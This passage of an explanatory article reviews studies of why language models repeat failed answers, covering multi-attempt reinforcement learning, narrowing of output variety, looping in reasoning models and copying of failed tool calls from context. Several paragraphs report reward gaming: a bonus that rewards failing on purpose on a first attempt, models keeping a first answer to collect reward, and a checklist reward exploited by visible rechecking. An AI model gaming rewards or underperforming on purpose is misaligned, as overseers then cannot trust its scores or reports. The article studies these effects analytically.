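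Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained one copy on single attempts and another on exchanges of one to five attempts, and told the second copy how many attempts it had left. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a second attempt raised accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5% for the multi-attempt copy, but only from 42.3% to 43.2% for the single-attempt copy. The multi-attempt copy therefore corrected about 13% of its wrong answers on the second attempt, and the single-attempt copy corrected under 2%.

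Chung and colleagues also penalised wrong answers, but they did not penalise repetition or reduce the reward for later successes, so neither measure is necessary for the effect. Their evidence that the training also improves first attempts is weaker. The copy trained on several attempts scored higher on AIME 2024, by 20.0% to 13.3%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. It scored lower on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger.

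### Two studies from 2024

The two best-known earlier studies had already found models repeating themselves. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these experiments to Sutskever's example because it uses programs. The model writes a solution to a competitive programming problem, and the harness runs it on a set of public tests. If any test fails, the harness adds the results and error messages to the context and prompts the model for a new program. The model gets up to three attempts in total. The reward also depends on hidden tests, so the model can't succeed by copying the expected outputs from the feedback.

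Before this training, the chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters often resubmitted the same or nearly the same code, even though the error message was in the context. The researchers measured how many character sequences successive programs shared, because counting distinct programs would treat a program with one renamed variable as new. After training, the models made larger edits and repaired their errors more reliably.

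To check whether the models were using the feedback, the researchers then replaced it with the test results of a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer programs, but the chance that at least one of ten exchanges would succeed fell only slightly. This suggests that the models had learned both to act on an error message and to try something different when an attempt fails.

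Gehring and colleagues also ran single-turn RL on the same problems. The table gives the share of test problems solved with three programs, written either independently or one after another with feedback.

| Model | Training | Three independent programs | Three programs with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Chat model | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion | + single-turn RL | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8 billion | + multi-turn RL | 9.5% | 16.0% |
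| 70 billion | Chat model | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70 billion | + single-turn RL | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70 billion | + multi-turn RL | 30.3% | 40.1% |

These results suggest that single-turn RL doesn't always damage revision. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points from feedback before RL and 5.6 points after single-turn RL. The smaller model went from losing 1.1 points to gaining 1.0, though its independent attempts got worse. The results may differ from those of the mathematics experiments partly because an error message gives the model much more information than "try again". Model size may also matter. Gehring and colleagues think the larger model already had a weak ability to use feedback, which single-turn RL built on. Multi-turn RL helped both models much more than single-turn RL did.

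The same study contains some evidence that RL made the model's outputs less varied. When the 70-billion-parameter model could generate 100 programs per problem and submit ten of them, multi-turn RL raised its score only from 50.3% to 54.5%, a much smaller gain than with three programs. Gehring and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a sign of reduced variety, although a model that already solves half the problems also has less room to improve. If they are right, a model can become more likely to change its program within one exchange while its separate exchanges become more alike.

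*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder task, in which the model is not told whether its first answer was right. A fixed message says that there might be an error and asks for a corrected solution if there is one. Before the researchers applied any RL of their own, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%, which means it lost 30% of the answers it had first got right.

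Single-turn RL changed these figures to 61.8% and 59.4%. Accuracy still fell on the second attempt, but by 2.4 points instead of 11.2. By this measure, single-turn RL made the model more consistent, possibly because it became more likely to keep its first answer. A model that keeps its answer after a reply that carries no information about correctness will not spoil a correct answer, but the same habit looks like stubbornness in experiments where the reply only follows mistakes.

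### When repeating an answer pays

Kumar and colleagues then found that rewarding the second attempt did not teach the model to correct itself. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time. Their explanation is that a model can score equally well on the training problems by improving its answer on the second attempt or by giving the best possible answer first and repeating it.

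The starting model could have raised its accuracy on the second attempt from 41.4% to 52.6% just by copying every first answer, so training would find the repeating strategy first. Learning to make real repairs was a slower way to earn the same reward, because real repairs were rare. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in very small models trained from scratch on a puzzle. Before RL, the models hedged between an old rule and new evidence that it had stopped working. RL turned the hedging into firm decisions, in whichever direction the reward favoured. When the right action was rare, a training run learned it everywhere or not at all. To have an even chance of learning it, a run needed about 35 groups of attempts in which that action won.

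Kumar and colleagues solved the problem by changing the reward. In the first stage they trained only the second attempt and kept the first close to the starting model's behaviour, so that the model had mistakes to practise correcting. In the second stage they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus of α × (second score − first score). With α equal to 2, the total reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. This bonus rewards the model for failing on purpose the first time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages that, and first-attempt accuracy was 60.0%, close to the 61.8% of single-turn RL. Second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%, and the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.4% of the problems.

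Later work simplified this by telling the model when it is wrong. Chung and colleagues argue that the two stages were necessary only because the model had a strong incentive to copy its first attempt. They and Liu and colleagues ask for a second attempt only after a wrong answer, so copying the first attempt can never succeed and ordinary RL is enough. The drawback is that the model never practises keeping a correct answer when it is mistakenly told that the answer is wrong. In the letter puzzle, where the grader wrongly rejected "X = 1", this kind of training would have encouraged the model to change its answer.

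Other recent methods use feedback differently. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it when every sampled answer to a problem fails, a case in which the model learns nothing from ordinary RL. The model tries again with a written description of the common mistake in its context, but without the failed answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.3% on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary RL. These scores are for single attempts, so they show that feedback during training can improve a model's first answers, but not whether the model repeats itself less. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) deals with conversations in which the facts arrive over several messages and the model keeps its early answer. It derives the training signal from the answers that the same model gives when it receives all the facts at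 once.

These experiments support a narrower claim than Sutskever's suggestion that RL makes models single-minded. Single-turn RL often leaves small models repeating wrong mathematics answers, and RL over several attempts reduces the repetition when the model receives accurate feedback that it has failed. How the model is trained matters more than whether the training is RL. Rewarding only the first attempt does not train the model to improve on a second, and rewarding an unchanged answer teaches it not to change its answer.

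Multi-turn RL also has drawbacks. It made the 8-billion-parameter model of Gehring and colleagues slightly worse at independent attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that it helped models recover from planted errors, but the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they allowed fewer turns. On their coding task, the reward for whole exchanges rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. A model trained to recover over many turns may therefore be a poor choice for someone who can give it only one or two.

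## Comparisons of released models: variety of solutions and looping text

Researchers who can't afford to train their own models can compare released checkpoints, which are saved versions of models that anyone can download to repeat the test. But two released checkpoints rarely differ only in RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, lists four stages after pre-training: supervised training on a few thousand worked examples, RL, more supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and other tasks, and another round of RL aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing R1 with its base model measures the combined effect of all four.

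Distillation complicates these comparisons. It is supervised fine-tuning that trains a model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1. These had no RL training of their own, but R1 did, so some of their habits may still come from RL.

### Distinct ways of solving a problem

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of checkpoint at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters: base models, base models after RL, base models after distillation, and distilled models after RL. They sampled 256 answers to each problem from three sets of competition mathematics questions. They grouped answers whose full reasoning shared most of its short character sequences, so solutions that differ by only a few words count as one path.

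RL reduced the number of distinct wrong paths, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. Distillation added correct paths and left the wrong ones in place. RL usually reduced the number of correct paths too, and the 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on short Python exercises. However, RL barely changed the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on two of the three mathematics sets, where it hadn't improved accuracy either, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained correct paths from RL.

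The number of distinct wrong paths falls partly because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers. If a model draws its wrong answers evenly from 100 wrong paths and 200 of its 256 answers are wrong, they will cover about 87 of those paths. If RL raises its accuracy so that only 50 are wrong, they will cover about 40, even though the wrong answers are no more alike than before. Higher accuracy can't explain the fall in distinct correct paths this way, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to count, so that fall is better evidence of narrowing.

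Matsutani and colleagues also split the reasoning into sentences and sorted them into 2,000 kinds of step. After RL, the models used largely the same kinds of step as before but concentrated on fewer of them. Distillation changed the kinds of step much more and spread the reasoning more evenly over them. Both RL and distillation made the models return to earlier kinds of step more often, which the researchers link to backtracking and checking.

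The researchers did not control for differences in training data. The distilled models learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the RL models learned only from their own attempts. The correct paths that supervised fine-tuning seems to add may therefore come mostly from the stronger model. The researchers found the same pattern when they distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a different dataset with one solution per problem, but a stronger model had written those solutions too.

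*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* seems to find the opposite, that supervised fine-tuning is the main cause of lost variety. It follows three lines of the open Olmo 3 models, all built from the same 7-billion-parameter base. It measures variety by using a separate model to convert each final answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then taking the average distance between 16 answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

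| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferred and rejected answers | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained on reasoning from two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained on data from many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, RL directly on the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Matsutani and colleagues compare whole reasoning texts, whereas the Olmo study removes the reasoning and compares the remaining text. A model could reason in many ways and still end with much the same answer.

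The Olmo figures also show how much the effect of RL depends on the model it starts from. The same RL method slightly increased variety in the Think line, which already had little variety before RL, and reduced it in the Instruct line. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct line's drop during RL equaled 37% of the base model's variety. RL may have preserved variety in the RL-Zero models because it changed them so little. They solved only 50–61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

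### When fewer wrong paths are a gain

Someone who asks once benefits from a model having fewer wrong paths if that means fewer wrong answers. Someone who asks again after a failure also benefits if the model never returns to a rejected path, because it then reaches a correct one sooner. Having few wrong paths does harm only if the model keeps returning to them or if the correct path has disappeared as well.

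The Olmo study measures variety again among correct answers only, to estimate how much of the lost variety was just lost mistakes. On one set of Python exercises, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety was errors. The remaining share was 38% on another Python set, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise formatting instructions. These figures cover all the fine-tuning stages, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

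Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model's answers were nearly all alike and partly because it had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model do worse, because the models tended to give the misconception and sampling more answers made it more likely to be chosen.

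Losing variety is most clearly a fault when the goal is to find one very good answer. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose improvements to a program that trains a small language model. An automated system wrote the code for each idea, ran it and measured the small model's loss (its error in predicting unseen text). The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the experiment failed to run.

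Before training, 51 of 128 sampled ideas either swapped one normalisation layer for another or kept a running average of the model's parameters, both of which are standard ideas. By training epoch 68, 119 of 128 did. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch showed no clear upward trend. The model's reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run.

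The reward explains much of this. The unmodified program had a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best program that Si and colleagues found in the same setting, using a different search method and a stronger model, had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to match the average reward of a harmless change that always runs. RL with this reward should therefore favour safe ideas. The model also trained on only one prompt, which is extremely narrow. Penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier ideas brought no clear gains in the first epochs, so the researchers stopped those runs early.

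### How often models get stuck repeating text

Reasoning models also sometimes repeat the same sentence within a single answer until they reach the length limit. This resembles the single-mindedness Sutskever described, though no user is involved. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. A looser rule of ten tokens repeated ten times mostly added false alarms, such as a formula that needed repeating.

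How often a model loops depends on the temperature, T, a setting that adjusts the probability of each possible next token before the model samples one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which favours likely tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. The table shows how often models looped at temperature 0.

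| Model | Last main training stage | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Imitating R1 | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Imitating R1 | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | Imitating R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | Imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating o3-mini | 43% |
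| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Light RL on Phi-4-reasoning | 45% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with RL as the main cause. The OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model that hardly loops, yet the smaller one loops more than seven times as often. A perfect copy would loop as often as QwQ-32B, so the gap must come from what the smaller model failed to learn. The Phi-4 pair comes closest to a comparison before and after RL, and its two looping rates are almost the same. But the RL was light, so the pair is weak evidence about models that have had a lot of it.

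*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The Phi-4 models again looped at nearly the same rate, on 41.2% of problems before RL and 41.9% after. QwQ-32B looped on 30% of the problems and the R1-distilled Qwen of the same size on 50%. Most kinds of model got stuck repeating digits, but loops of whole sentences occurred mainly in reasoning models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had sentence loops on 1.7% of problems, compared with 10.4% for its reasoning version.

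Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size or distillation, which appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' data, looping rates among the R1-distilled Qwen models also fall with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models show no such trend, and one distilled 8-billion-parameter model loops on only 15% of problems. Size seems to matter within some model families, but it predicts looping poorly across them.

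### How imperfect learning produces loops

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways errors in learning could cause loops. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose a model's training examples contain n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the examples take the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating the problem, with probability p. If the model can't tell the situations apart, the best it can do is give the easy step probability p and each of the n correct steps probability (1 − p)/n (their Proposition 3.1).

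Let q₀ be the model's probability for the easy step and qᵢ its probability for hard step i. The model's average training loss is −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when each one is proportional to the number in front of its logarithm.

With p = 0.3 and five situations the model can't tell apart, the easy step of restating the problem has probability 0.3 and each hard step has 0.7/5 = 0.14. So although the examples took the correct step 70% of the time, the model always restates the problem at temperature 0. If that leads back to the same situation, it restates the problem forever. Three such situations are enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23, which is still below 0.3. At temperature 1 the model would soon leave the loop, because it takes the easy step only 30% of the time, but its next step would be correct only 14%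 of the time.

To test this, the researchers trained an 85-million-parameter model from scratch to navigate from a start point through a junction to a goal at the end of one of five branches. The example routes took a correct step 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. At temperature 0, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, the right choice became easier to learn and the loops disappeared.

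The other mechanism involves much smaller errors that recur. The example routes chose each branch with equal probability and tried again after reaching a dead end. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the junction. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second choice on 60%. The model never acts on its second choice at temperature 0, so copying its own earlier moves doesn't fully explain the persistence. The model reached the goal 44% of the time at temperature 0 and about 99% of the time at higher temperatures. When the examples slightly favoured untried branches, the model no longer went back to a failed branch at temperature 0, though it sometimes did at higher temperatures.

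A version that combines the two mechanisms comes closest to the two-bug loop. It has ten branches, and the examples choose the correct one half the time and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. The model can't tell the branches apart until it has tried one and hit a dead end. It can then recognise that branch, and the best estimate of its probability is still 0.125. The nine untried branches share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so at temperature 0 the model goes back to the branch that has just failed.

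The same calculation gives a similar result after two failures. Each failed branch keeps its probability of 0.125, and the eight untried ones get about 0.094 each, so either failed branch is still more likely than any untried one. A model trained only by imitation would therefore keep returning to a small set of answers that have already failed. This may not happen in real debugging, where a user's complaint should make the failed program less likely, whereas nothing in this experiment's example routes discouraged going back to a dead end.

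Some evidence from real models supports the hard-step mechanism. The 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 got stuck on a problem about pairing letters into words, repeating that each word is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer off just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the model and its teacher at temperature 0.7. With GPT-5 as the judge, they found one of the ideas needed to solve the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. Most models also looped more on harder problems. The Phi-4 models were an exception and often looped after finding the answer, repeating that they were about to present it.

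### What RL could add

RL-trained models can still loop. Pipis and colleagues point out that RL resembles training a model to imitate the best of several of its own attempts, so some steps can still be too hard to learn. RL could also make an existing loop worse by sharpening the model's probabilities, much as a lower temperature does. In the example with five hard steps, squaring the probabilities raises the probability of the easy step from 30% to 48%. However, an answer that loops until it runs out of space normally scores 0, so RL should discourage looping on problems the model sometimes solves.

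The choice of reward also affects looping. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, trained models with rewards based partly on a checklist of good reasoning. When they gave the whole answer one checklist score, a model could get a higher reward by visibly rechecking its work. With this reward, 48.1% of answers to AIME 2025 problems got caught in repeated self-correction. Scoring each step separately and limiting how much the checklist could add to the reward reduced this to 26.5%. Their definition of looping is looser than that of Pipis and colleagues, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

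Even a model that rarely loops can do so when it continues another model's flawed reasoning. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the small OpenThinker3 model reached a contradiction, restarted, and made the same mistake several more times before getting stuck in a different loop. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B take over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts, but when it took over at the final loop, it got stuck there in all five.

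## Experiments on what the conversation itself does to the model

QwQ-32B either solved the problem about numbers divisible by 22 or got stuck, depending only on the text it had to continue. This points to the strongest alternative to the RL explanation, which is that the model copies failed attempts from its context. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the conversation.

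### Measuring the effect of a recorded failure

Many models work as agents, which act by writing tool calls, such as a command to look up a contact. When a call fails, the harness usually adds the call and its error message to the context and lets the model try again. Gumaan measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, using a quantity called corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + failure)

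Here a is the failed call, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model writes a in that context. G is positive when recording the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative when it makes a repeat more likely. If the probability of a bad call is 0.02 beforehand and 0.10 after the failure is recorded, G is log 0.02 − log 0.10, or about −1.61 in natural logarithms.

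One test environment was a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as managing files and calendars. The other was program repair, where the model had to fix short Python functions and saw the interpreter's real error output. Gumaan made the failed calls by damaging correct ones, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name.

The gain was negative for all six models on tool calls and for all three that Gumaan tested on program repair. On tool calls it averaged −17.38 for the whole call, or about −1.03 per token, which multiplies each token's odds by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

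| Model | Parameters | Corrective gain | Failed call's share before | Failed call's share after | Exact repeats at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | −23.9 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | −18.6 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | −13.9 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | −21.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | −12.4 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
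| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | −13.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

At temperature 0, no model wrote the failed call before seeing it fail. Afterwards, the models copied it token for token in 19% of cases on average, but nearly all of these copies came from the three SmolLM2 models. Seeing the failed call also made the correct call more likely, because the two usually differ in only one detail. But the failed call's log-probability rose by about 13 units more than the correct call's, so the models shifted towards the wrong choice.

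### Copying the call or misreading the error

A negative gain could mean that the model doesn't understand the error message, or that it copies text it can see. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that the harness had recorded the call. The copying term is the change in the call's log-probability from before the attempt to after the neutral message. The meaning term is the further change when the real error message replaces the neutral one. The two terms add up to −G. In the example above, if the call's probability after the neutral message is 0.09, the copying term is log(0.09/0.02) ≈ 1.50 and the meaning term is log(0.10/0.09) ≈ 0.11, which add up to 1.61.

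On tool calls, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was small and had the wrong sign. The error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. On program repair, the interpreter's output pushed the models away from the failed program, but far too weakly to offset copying. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, copying raised the log-probability of the failed program by 71.0 and the error output lowered it by 0.7.

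The model was more likely to repeat a failed call when the context contained another copy of it. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the call, and much more likely when the same call had already failed twice or three times. Other changes to the error message barely affected repetition, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. When the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead, the original call was about 13.7 units of log-probability less likely than when its own failure was on record, so much of the effect depends on the exact text of the call.

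### Changing what the harness keeps

If the text of a failed call makes a repeat more likely, the harness can remove that text and keep the diagnosis. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description, such as a note that the first attempt failed because of a badly formatted argument. This removed 76% of the effect on tool calls, but the average gain was still negative, at about −4.1, so a repeat remained more likely than before the first attempt. On program repair, the gain became positive. On the models that received both, a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as a full description, which suggests that removing the call mattered more than how the harness described it. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat.

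These measurements concern a single decision. Gumaan also ran the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 24 office tasks at temperature 0, with up to six steps per task.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also has an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
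| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but stops the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses a description and stops the model from repeating the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the attempt restores the original input, so at temperature 0 the model repeats its original answer. At a higher temperature it could give a different answer by chance, so this result is much weaker evidence about systems that sample their answers.

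Less repetition also didn't mean more success. When told not to repeat calls, the model solved four more tasks than it did with the usual harness, although the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to separate from chance. One task shows why stopping repeats may not help. The model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file, but it wrote the same invalid call five times. When the harness blocked that call, the model kept most of it and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. It hadn't worked out what was wrong, and changing the context was unlikely to fix that.

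*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends clearing the context before every retry. Yang's model gives the first attempt a success probability p₀ and every attempt after a failure a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]. The main evidence comes from the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Three independent attempts at the first attempt's success rate would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the observed 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, and Yang attributes the drop from p₀ to p₁ to failed attempts left in the context.

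The fit is weak evidence for that cause because Yang fitted a formula with two unknowns to only two numbers. Differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, since the problems left after the first attempt are harder than average. Another agent, USEagent, started afresh every time and solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five. From those figures, Yang's formula gives a success rate of about 7% for each later attempt, even though the context contained no earlier failure. Yang attributes the gap between the first attempt and later ones to differences in difficulty, which could also explain much of Verdent's gap. The proof that a clean restart always helps assumes that a failure in the context lowers the chance of success.

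### Larger models and their own earlier replies

Gumaan's largest model is tiny by current standards. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank as the models grew because the larger models copied less. They did not get better at using the error messages. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan argues against treating it as a threshold.

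All six models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow instructions. Gumaan tested no base model and compared no model before and after RL, so these experiments can't show when the copying started. Older work suggests that it starts in pre-training. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model that learns to predict such text well will learn to expect repetition. The paper infers that larger models learn this better. That is somewhat at odds with Gumaan's results, but the paper examines recurring words in ordinary text, while Gumaan examines the repetition of a whole call that has just failed.

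RL could still make copying worse. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences that were already likely gained more probability from each repetition than unlikely ones. Narrowing makes a model's top answer more likely, so it might also make that answer harder to abandon once it is in the context. That paper tested repeated sentences in ordinary text, so the link is only plausible. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes another route, in which models fall back on repetition when they are unsure what to write next, smaller models more often than larger ones. This kind of repetition would show up most on problems the model can't solve.

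Larger models also rely too much on what they wrote earlier. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code. Another model, acting as judge, found similar problems in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) and in 39% of conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

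Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. The judge no longer flagged any of the 96 cases they retested. This rules out conversation length as the cause, but the result is less striking than it sounds because the judge was looking for errors carried over from earlier replies, and unrelated text contains hardly anything to carry over.

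*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested three newer models on questions whose details arrive over several messages, a setting in which models tend to stick to an answer they gave too early. Removing all the model's replies from the conversation raised accuracy from 60.4% to 74.5% for gpt-5.4, from 51.3% to 69.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 60.4% to 68.2% for Kimi-K2.6. An earlier model had often failed on these questions, so the gains may be smaller on a typical set.

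In customer-service tasks that required tool calls, the three models completed between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full context and none without their own messages. Removing those messages also removed the results of their diagnostic calls, so the models repeated the calls until they ran out of steps. Missing history can therefore cause loops even in models far larger than Gumaan's, while keeping the history makes some wrong answers harder to correct. Whether to keep the earlier messages depends on whether they contain something the model still needs.

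Asking a second model to clean up the conversation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the same study, one model extracted the user's requirements for another model to use. When the extracting model was also given the earlier answers, accuracy on the final task fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in programming, in a single run of each. Instructing it to rely only on the user's messages didn't close the gap. This fits Gumaan's finding that an instruction does little to counter text in the model's context.

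Less accurate information can sometimes help an agent get out of a loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) gave an agent a mechanical puzzle and found that more accurate observations of its surroundings did not improve its performance. When the agent did better with less accurate observations, it also repeated sequences of actions less often. This may be because errors in the observations change the context between attempts, so the model no longer receives nearly the same input each time.

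### Planted mistakes in ten models

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by planting answers in their conversations. In one version, the model appears to have already answered the question one or more times, and the user asks it again. In the other, the user suggests an answer. Neither version includes feedback that the answer is wrong, whereas Gumaan's experiments and the "try again" exchanges in multi-attempt RL do.

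On 43 problems about shapes and how they intersect, the planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. The table gives average accuracy over 50 attempts per problem.

| Model | No planted answer | Two earlier wrong replies | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

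Nam and colleagues report average losses across the three models of 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming, relative to each model's original accuracy. In mathematics, the average loss was between 20 and 23 percentage points. The programming figure comes from 50 problems per model that the model had failed on its first try, so it applies only to hard problems.

Accuracy fell further as more mistakes were planted. The next table shows three small models' average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, by number of wrong earlier replies.

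| Model | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58.0% | 48.1% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 41.2% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.1% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 49.3% |

When the models answered wrongly, they mostly repeated the planted answer. On GPQA, with five planted replies, between 65% and 94% of the seven smaller models' wrong answers matched the planted one. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only a third would have matched. The researchers chose the planted option at random from the wrong ones, so the models weren't simply making mistakes they were already likely to make.

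The planted replies also narrowed the models' answers without any training. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model saw only the question, its answers had an entropy of 0.86 bits over the four options. Entropy fell to 0.20 bits with five copies of a wrong reply in the context and to zero with ten, when the model chose the same option in all 50 samples. Entropy measured late in a conversation therefore can't show whether RL has narrowed the model. Testing that requires measuring the first answer separately.

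Correct answers can have a similar effect. One programming exercise asks whether swapping at most two of three letters can put them in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts. Nam and colleagues then showed it a correct but clumsy solution, a table listing the answer for every possible order, repeated five times as if it were Claude's own earlier reply. Claude then wrote the same table-based program in all 50 attempts.

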